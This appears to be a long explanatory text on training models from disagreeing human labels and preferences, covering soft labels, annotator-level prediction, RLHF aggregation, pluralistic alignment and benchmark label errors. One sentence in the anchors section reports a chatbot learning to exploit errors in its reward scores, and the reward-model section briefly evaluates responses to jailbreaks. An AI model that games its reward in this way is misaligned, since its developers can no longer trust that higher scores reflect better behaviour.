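A candidate set has no shares for the model to match, so the developer must decide which predictions count as good. Suppose a LabelMe photograph has the set {street, inside city}, and the model gives "street" 50%, "inside city" 20% and the other six categories 30% between them. The loss could be any of these:

| Loss | Value | Prediction it favours |
|---|---|---|
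| −log of the set's total probability | −log 0.7 = 0.36 | Any split within the set |
| Smallest loss among the set's labels | −log 0.5 = 0.69 | Certainty about the model's current favourite |
| Average loss over the set's labels | (0.69 + 1.61) / 2 = 1.15 | An even split |
| Largest loss among the set's labels | −log 0.2 = 1.61 | An even split |

The total-probability loss fits the case where exactly one label in the set is true. At each step, training raises the candidates' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, here 71% for "street" and 29% for "inside city". If similar photographs have the set {street, tall building}, "street" is the only label in every set, so each photograph raises its probability until it gradually overtakes the alternatives. This works only if the true label is in each set and the sets of similar items differ. On the forum, a set containing both answers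 always has a total probability of 1 and a loss of zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

If several labels can be true at once, a better choice is a separate yes-or-no output for each label, with its own cross-entropy loss. These outputs need not add up to one, so the classifier can learn each label's acceptance rate from response sets.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, tried the smallest, average and largest losses on datasets with several votes per item. All three ranked at the bottom of 13 alternatives to majority voting. The smallest loss did consistently worse than majority voting on an Arabic dataset and on ChaosNLI. This makes sense because, with 100 votes per item, a single stray vote puts a label in the set, and predicting that label then gives as low a loss as predicting the most popular answer. The result is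 a good reason not to reduce votes to sets before training, but it provides little evidence about data that are available only as sets.

### How much soft labels help

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) directly compared soft and majority labels in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, the current version of *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They used existing networks to turn texts and photographs into embeddings and trained only a small classifier on those embeddings, ten times with each kind of label.

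| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, many of them disputed | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN politeness ratings | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

KL divergence fell by an average of 20% over the three datasets. The paper gives the average as 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. Accuracy was significantly better on ChaosNLI and statistically equal on the other two. Kohli's stronger classifier, which was right on about 77% of ChaosNLI items, gained less than a percentage point from soft labels, so the accuracy gain may shrink as models improve.

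Comparisons like this can overstate the benefit of soft labels when the baseline uses a dataset's original labels, because collecting new votes also corrects wrong labels, which can raise accuracy on its own. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people relabel images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic set of deliberately ambiguous digits. Each image received about six labels. They then trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table shows the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most capable of their three small models.

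| Images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, annotators divided | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, annotators divided | +4.4 | +4.4 |

The new votes changed the top label on about a third of the synthetic images, so most of the 18.8-point gain on the unanimous ones came from fixing labels. Soft labels affected predicted shares much more than accuracy. KL divergence on disputed images fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels on MNIST, and from 0.91 to 0.48 on the synthetic digits. It barely changed on unanimous images. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that digits and small models may not represent harder tasks.

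A project that needs a single answer can train on both gold labels and annotators' vote shares. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave a model one output for the gold label and another for the vote shares, and added the two losses together. They used the second output only to improve the first. In part-of-speech tagging, accuracy rose from 85.7% with the gold-label output alone to 86.8% with both. The gain persisted when the researchers replaced the gold labels with majority votes, so it did not come merely from combining two sources of labels.

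### The two simplest methods against twelve others

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets that covered hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny, moral sentiment, sentence pairs and legal problems. They used both small language models of about 100 million parameters and LLaMA 3, which has 8 billion. They scored each combination with six measures, some of which check only the top answer while others compare the whole set of shares.

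Repeated labelling and soft labels did best. Each clearly beat majority voting in 68 of 78 settings, where a setting is a combination of one dataset, one model and one measure. At least one of the two was among the top methods in 90% of settings. They usually matched or beat even methods trained directly on the measure used for scoring. In the average ranking, the two ways of combining annotator-specific outputs came fourth and fifth, and a version of the method with both a majority-label and a soft-label output came seventh.

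Each of the simple methods failed to clearly beat majority voting in ten settings. Fifteen of these 20 failures, mostly with LLaMA, were on measures that check only the top answer. Majority labels are apparently enough for a large model to learn to name the most popular answer. Seven of the failures were on ArMIS, an Arabic misogyny dataset with only about 1,000 items and three annotators per item, where results varied widely between runs.

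With LLaMA, repeated labelling performed better than soft labels on ChaosNLI and on a dataset of hate speech about Brexit. The two methods have the same average loss, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a soft label constrains the model to fit all the vote shares at every step, while single votes constrain how it approaches those shares less. A large model may have enough capacity to benefit from the looser constraint. They ruled out longer training as the cause, since training on soft labels for as many steps did not help.

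They have not tested the capacity explanation, and the CIFAR-10 experiment complicates it because a small network also did better there with changing hard labels, though only when votes were scarce. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so scarcity cannot explain LLaMA's result, and the two findings may have different causes.

Repeated labelling made the ChaosNLI training file 100 times larger, and training a large model on a file that size takes a lot of compute. Cycling through the votes, one per pass, would avoid this, but a model trained for only ten passes, as in these experiments, would be trained on just ten of each item's 100 votes. Soft labels are the sensible starting point for most projects. Repeated labelling is worth trying when the model is large and the dataset is small.

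### Predicting what a particular person will say

The LeWiDi competitions ("learning with disagreements") compare such systems on common data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had two tasks: predicting the share of annotators who chose each label, and predicting the label each named annotator gave. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

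Two of the four datasets are large, with hundreds of annotators. In one, annotators judged whether replies on social media were ironic, and in the other, they rated how sarcastic a response was from 1 to 6. In each of the two small datasets, the same four annotators labeled all 500 items. One contains pairs of questions rated for similarity in meaning, and the other is the first round of VariErr.

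Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks overall. The baseline in the table always predicts the most common answer, or the most common set of shares, in the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within one dataset's pair of columns.

| Dataset | Shares: baseline | Shares: Opt-ICL | Shares: best team | Individuals: baseline | Individuals: Opt-ICL | Individuals: best team |
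|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Similar questions | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| VariErr | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

For irony, the shares score adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares, so predicting 90:10 for a 60:40 item gives an error of 0.6. The individual score is the proportion of wrong labels. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Predicting how a particular person will judge irony remains hard, even with dozens of that person's earlier answers.

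Opt-ICL relies on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Sorensen and Choi began with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it first on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition data, with each training prompt containing the labels of one annotator. To predict a new label, the system proceeds as follows:

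1. It writes a prompt with the task description, the annotator's background, and as many of that person's past labels as fit, usually between 16 and 35.
2. It adds the new item and reads off the model's probability for each possible label.
3. For the individual task, it submits the likeliest label, or the middle of the distribution when the labels form a scale.
4. For the shares task, it averages the probabilities over the annotators who labelled the item, on some datasets mixing in the single-label predictions.

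Cutting the prompt to one past label raised the error on similar questions from 0.119 to 0.216, and also raised it on the other three datasets. Removing information about the annotators' backgrounds made no significant difference except on irony, where the error rose only from 0.289 to 0.295. Someone's earlier answers therefore appear to be much better evidence of their judgement than their age or gender. Skipping the training on competition data raised the irony error to 0.316, no better than the baseline.

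The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, needed no training. It gave GPT-4o ten past labels from each annotator and scored 0.300 on irony and 0.172 on sarcasm. It copied personal habits well, such as one annotator's unusually frequent use of the middle of the scale. It did worse on items that look straightforward, where the models often predicted that everyone would agree. One such item was the reply "How old are you?" to a post about how much old Indian coins used to buy, which most annotators found ironic.

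On the two small datasets, the team twinhter had the best scores with a much smaller model, which it trained on a separate example for each pair of text and annotator. All three leading teams used the annotators' written explanations on these datasets, though few projects collect such explanations. The three also predicted each annotator's label first and then averaged the predictions to get the shares. This approach is not essential, since another team tied for first place on the irony shares, with a score of 0.428, using no information about annotators.

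Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the scores do not show how well the systems would predict a new person's labels. Predicting individuals is also slow. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours to predict about 18,700 irony labels on one high-end processor, or 4.5 seconds per label, though Sorensen and Choi had not optimised it for speed. A forum that needs only the share of users who would object could use a soft-label model, which would take far less compute.

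### Rewarding a language model for matching the votes

Language models can also write their predicted shares as text, such as "offensive: 0.6, not offensive: 0.4". Developers can then train them by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, reward each answer by how closely it matches the votes:

reward = (H(p) / log C) × (1 − JS distance between the written shares and p)

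C is the number of possible labels. JS (Jensen–Shannon) distance is related to KL divergence and runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. The first factor is the entropy of the votes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues include it to give disputed items more influence.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ChaosNLI and two emotion datasets. They compared it with the same model without this training, and with versions trained using either a reward based on the majority label or the matching reward without the entropy factor.

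| Dataset and measure | No training | Majority reward | Matching reward | With entropy factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, JS distance | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| ChaosNLI, accuracy | 60.3% | 69.9% | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| MSP-Podcast, JS distance | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| MSP-Podcast, accuracy | 42.1% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| GoEmotions, JS distance | 0.681 | 0.542 | 0.449 | 0.465 |
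| GoEmotions, accuracy | 36.1% | 59.5% | 61.1% | 60.0% |

On ChaosNLI, the full method's JS distance was 62% lower than with the majority reward, which had made the predicted shares worse than no training at all. The majority reward is simply the probability that the model writes for the most popular label, so the best strategy is to write 100%. Rewarding the probability of a randomly drawn vote would not fix this. For the forum comment, the expected reward would be

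0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is still highest at q = 1. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because its logarithm makes the penalty grow without limit as the predicted probability of an answer that people gave approaches zero.

The entropy factor probably contributes less than the table suggests. The training method generates four answers for each item, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the four answers would earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 without the factor. The best answer then gets an adjusted reward of 0.15 / 0.112 = 1.34. If the factor halves all four rewards, it also halves the numerator and the standard deviation, so the result is still 1.34. By the published formula, the factor therefore has almost no effect on disputed items. It does remove unanimous items from training, because their entropy is zero and so every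 answer gets zero reward. Each result also comes from a single run, so the extra 3.2 points of accuracy on ChaosNLI could be chance.

The matching reward explains most of the gain, but other methods have matched people's votes more closely on some data. An earlier system reached a JS distance of 0.285 on MSP-Podcast, compared with 0.544 for Wu and colleagues' model, and another did slightly better on one half of ChaosNLI. These comparisons are rough because the models and set-ups differ. Wu and colleagues did not train the same model with ordinary soft-label cross-entropy, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning was worth the extra computing.

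### When everyone agrees and the rule is still unclear

Training data can be ambiguous even when all the annotators agree. Suppose every offensive comment in the forum's training set contains an insulting word and is addressed to another user, and no inoffensive comment has either feature. A classifier could then fit the labels perfectly by flagging comments with insulting words or by flagging comments addressed to another user.

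| Comment | Insulting word | Addressed to a user | Label | Rule 1: insulting word | Rule 2: addressed to a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You idiot" | Yes | Yes | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| "Lovely weather today" | No | No | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| "That plan is idiotic" | Yes | No | None yet | Offensive | Not offensive |
| "You don't belong here" | No | Yes | None yet | Not offensive | Offensive |

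Both rules have a loss of zero, and soft labels would not help because the votes are unanimous. Both rules would also get perfect scores on a test set drawn from the same comments. Which rule the model learns depends on which pattern it picks up more easily, or on the random numbers that set its initial weights. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and other researchers at Google found that models that differed only in those random numbers could score equally well on ordinary test data and then behave differently under new conditions.

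*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains several outputs that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data from where the model will be used. On the forum, one output might learn rule 1 and another rule 2. The second stage uses a few new labels to choose between them. The forum's policy counts only attacks on people as offensive, so a single label marking "That plan is idiotic" as not offensive rules out rule 1. In the paper's experiments, the method performed much better than existing methods on data that fit several rules.

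The method can only separate rules that give different answers on the unlabelled comments. If insulting words and direct address always occur together there too, the outputs will give the same answers. The outputs may also not learn the right rule. Rule 2 would flag "You were right about the weather", so the forum needs a rule based on what the comment says about the person. If the owners already suspect which features overlap, they can look for comments that have one without the other and pay annotators to label those first.

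## Training on preferences that conflict

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in too many ways for anyone to list in advance. Developers instead show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Suppose the forum's owners want a chatbot to reply to users who ask why their comment disappeared. Answer A says bluntly that the comment broke the rule on insults. Answer B says so gently and at greater length. Six of ten raters choose A and four choose B.

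### From choices to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a score r. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the choices as closely as possible. For a 60:40 split, the best gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

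In the second stage, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original version:

aim = average score − (1/β) × KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot)

A larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r). If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, it gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. This is one form of preference collapse, in which a chatbot almost always gives the answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred.

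### What one score leaves out

A gap of 0.405, like the share of votes in a forced choice, is consistent with two very different groups of raters. Everyone might lean slightly towards blunt answers and choose them 60% of the time, or six in ten might always want blunt answers and the rest always gentle ones. A blunt answer disappoints nobody much in the first group, but in the second it fails the same four in ten raters every time.

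One choice per person cannot distinguish the two groups, but two choices can. Suppose each rater compares a blunt and a gentle answer to two different questions:

| | Blunt both times | One of each | Gentle both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Two firm camps | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a general version of this result. One comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong views, but two are enough under mild conditions. Collecting the second comparison costs little, but linking it to the first requires annotator identifiers.

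Comparisons also omit people's reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that raters cannot indicate whether they are choosing what they like or what they think is good for the public.

### What ordinary training averages over

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they applied or their mood that day. A reward model has to average over all of it.

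Ordinary preference training provably combines people's conflicting preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives, and the reward model ranks answers by this count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

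Under the Borda count, an answer can lose even when a majority of raters rank it first. Suppose the chatbot has a third possible answer, C, which is polite but short. Six raters rank the answers A, C, B, and four rank them C, B, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, C beats A by 14 points to 12.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
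|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (gentle and long) | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C (polite and short) | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

C gets the highest score even though six in ten people prefer A to C. If the developer first reduces each comparison to a majority label, as many do, A beats both B and C and comes first. A also comes first if B is not among the candidates, even though B is no one's favourite. These seemingly technical decisions about the data determine which answer the chatbot learns to give.

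Raters can exploit the rule too. If A's six supporters pretend to like C least, C's count falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters this incentive to misreport their preferences.

The averaging can also harm a minority with a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading about the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of the 80% of students for whom it is irrelevant and gives 10 points to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it scores 1.39 lower than leaving the grant out because 80% of raters vote against it.

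No training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because they don't record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could favour the people with the most extreme views.

### Learning a range of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs an average μ and a spread σ:

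P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a number. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each a probability. In both versions, an answer that people disagree about should have a wide range of scores, however much data the developer collects.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model was trained without labels showing which criterion applied, so the criterion was hidden context. The researchers calculated r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. With the average-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data,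 but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the mixture without those labels.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each one scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on harmless requests.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
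|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low end is the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range of scores because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so its low end is poor. The gain comes from using the low end, since using the average of the range did worse than a single score. The researchers compared existing answers and did not train a chatbot with the new scores.

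### Why a spread needs anchors

Comparisons alone do not determine how large the spread is. An average gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 predicts that 60% will choose A, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, although differences between people are mild in the first case and large in the second. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every average.

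They solve this with two anchors, which are fixed points on the scale. Besides comparing answers, someone judges whether each answer reaches a low standard τ₁, such as "acceptable", and a higher standard τ₂, such as "good". If shares q₁ and q₂ of judgements say that it does, the average and spread follow directly:

z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂)

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average and the spread are both 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is again 0. The average is still 1 but the spread is 2, so people rate the second answer just as highly on average but disagree about it more.

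Fang and colleagues train the reward model on both kinds of data at once, adding a loss for the comparisons to a smaller loss for the anchors. They use the raters' vote shares for the comparisons and test the trained models on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. The table gives the accuracy of models with 3 billion parameters, trained on two public datasets in which several people judged each pair.

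| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| One score, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Average and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Average and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

A spread without anchors brought no consistent benefit. With anchors, accuracy rose clearly on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P, where the plain model with vote shares remained ahead after training on MultiPref. Half the anchor labels worked nearly as well as all of them. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small chatbot and graded it with a separate, stronger reward model. The chatbot's grades stayed high with anchors, but when it was trained with the average-and-spread model without anchors,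 they soon fell because it learned to exploit errors in the scores.

These experiments do not show that the method measures disagreement between people. Existing datasets lack anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from another reward model or from LLM judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the table). Some of the gain may come from information about answer quality in those models' labels. Rescaling every average and spread also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so fixing the scale cannot by itself explain higher accuracy. The idea is still useful for data collection. Human raters could mark each answer as unacceptable, acceptable or good, which takes little time once they have read both.

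### Several reward functions instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the split by training a small ensemble of reward functions with weights that add up to one. Each function votes for the answer it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of votes for each answer equals the share of people who prefer it. On the forum's pair, a single function that votes for the majority answer gives it 100% of the vote instead of 60%, so its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Adding a second function that votes for the other answer, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, reduces the error to zero.

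Training adds one function at a time:

1. Train the first function on the observed vote shares. Suppose it votes for A.
2. Subtract the ensemble's prediction from the observed share, which gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for this pair.
3. Train the next function to fit these remaining errors. The negative number pushes it towards B.
4. Adjust all the weights to fit the vote shares, here to 0.6 and 0.4.
5. Repeat until the error on held-back data stops falling.

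The method requires only several votes per pair, not identifiers or demographic groups. In theory, halving the permitted error at most roughly doubles the number of functions needed in the ensemble. The developer can also remove functions that disagree with nearly everyone, with a limited loss of calibration.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues trained up to eight functions on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and a collection of Reddit summaries. In one dataset, the "raters" were ten existing reward models. Two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function on new requests, and the gains levelled off at about six. The functions ranked answers differently from one another, though less so on the Reddit data.

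The comparison favors the ensemble because it counts a single function's preference as all or nothing. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.405 also predicts 60% and would have no error on the forum's pair. The ensemble's advantage lies in training chatbots. A chatbot trained hard on one score ends up giving mostly blunt answers, whereas separate chatbots trained on the two functions would preserve both styles.

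The functions do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, and the method finds only one of them. The method also fits votes on pairs of answers, so it may be wrong about how many people would rank each of three answers first. Developers who need these figures have to collect full rankings or ask people to choose the best of several answers.

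### Are the recorded choices preferences?

Both remedies treat a 60:40 split as information about what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If the forum's raters had no view on tone and clicked at random, an ensemble calibrated to their votes would reproduce noise.

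Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the request, answer and model were exactly the same, and sorted them by likely cause:

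- In 25 cases, the person probably had no preference. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In four cases, the rater had probably misread something or misunderstood the task.
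- In one case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion.

These are shares of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings, and the causes are the researchers' interpretation. PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful requests are, and included differently worded requests with the same meaning. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

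Such instability can change the majority label. Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority judgement of harm on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency, but the difference could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

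They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their proposals for the harder cases take little effort on a small scale. A project can have raters repeat some comparisons later, as annotators can with labels, and can reword others and swap the order of the answers. A "no preference" button would let raters avoid inventing a view. If someone's choices change with the order or wording, the developer should fix the form or give those choices less weight. These checks cannot detect raters who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways, so the project also has to ask some raters what they meant.

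### When people would accept either answer

All ten raters may also find both answers acceptable, but a forced choice hides this. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to reward models, using the question of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is a reasonable answer for Malaysia as a whole, which was formed that year. A reward model trained to favour one date scores the other lower, even though the same person may accept both.

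Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers and three judges, who marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. On 85 of the questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers independently at that rate, regardless of content, an answer would have had majority support with probability 0.65² × (3 − 2 × 0.65) = 72%. The same formula then gives about an 80% chance that at least two of three answers have majority support. The study therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that the answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints. Some of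 the written reasons do support the claim about distinct viewpoints, but Chua and colleagues present them as illustrations and do not claim that 20 people represent Malaysia.

The practical advice is to let raters accept or reject each answer before they choose between them, similar to the response sets described earlier. If nearly everyone accepts both answers, the chatbot can give either and the 60:40 split hardly matters. If four in ten reject A, the split reflects a real conflict. An "acceptable" judgement can also serve as the lower of the two anchors.

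### Whose answer should the user get?

Better data show the developer what kind of split it is, but someone still has to decide how the chatbot should respond. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent people's differing preferences instead of merging them, offers several options. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

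Giving everyone the same compromise answer is the simplest option. It treats all users equally, and the developer has only one model to test. It is also the only option when the chatbot must act, for example by removing a comment. But answers that offend no one can be bland, which is an old criticism of the Borda count, and a compromise can leave out the paragraph about grants that a poorer student needs. When the disagreement is about policy, a written behaviour rule at least lets people challenge the compromise, which a learned score does not.

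The chatbot could instead present several views, an approach known as Overton pluralism. On car-free streets, it could set out the cases for expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving things as they are. This suits questions on which people want to make up their own minds. However, the longer answer will annoy someone who wanted a quick one, and somebody has to choose which views to include. Because a model can easily produce many opinions that few people hold, Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that real people support the views presented. Among the 29 studies that met their criteria for a clear aim and a clear human reference group, only four tested this kind of pluralism.

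A model's behaviour can also vary by user. The forum's chatbot could satisfy both groups by being blunt with people who like that and gentle with the rest, but it would first have to learn what each person wants. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, do this by finding the main ways choices differ across an anonymous crowd, then estimating a new user's priorities from a few comparisons. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as driving, where some users value speed and others prefer staying in the right-hand lane. It is uncertain how well it would carry over to conversation.

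A user's own choices are a safer guide to their preferences than their background, as they were for predicting annotators' labels. Models often exaggerate the differences between groups. Personalisation can also reinforce what users already believe, which Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues cite as a reason to offer a few reward functions rather than one per person.

Varying answers at random, in proportion to the vote shares, requires no information about the user. It works well for story ideas, where variety is welcome. It would be a poor choice for the forum, because four in ten of the users who wanted a blunt reply would get a gentle one. Matching the overall shares can also hide serious errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer an option. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall share of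 50%.

The forum can use different options for different cases. Tone is a matter of taste, so users can choose it in their settings. If a user asks whether the rule on insults is fair, the chatbot can give the main arguments on both sides. The reason given for removing a comment should be the same for everyone, because otherwise two users who broke the same rule could get different explanations.

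## Checking the test set for ambiguous and broken items

When the forum's owners run their model on the test set, a wrong gold label costs the model a mark for a correct answer. This matters little while the model makes many real mistakes. As models improve, though, faulty items make up a growing share of the ones they still fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test items are faulty and that every model fails all 50:

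| Accuracy on the 950 sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

A fault rate of 5% is realistic. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites an average label-error rate of 3.3% across ten major benchmarks (public tests that developers use to compare models). *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Faults can also distort comparisons between models, because faulty items that cluster in one subject or style of reasoning may penalise some families of models more than others (*HLE-Verified*, 2026).

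### A coding test with hidden requirements

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark that engineers had already checked once. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, whose maintainers have since fixed the problem. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. That fix has to pass every test in two hidden sets. One set fails on the old code and checks whether the problem is solved, and the other passes on the old code and checks whether the fix broke anything else.

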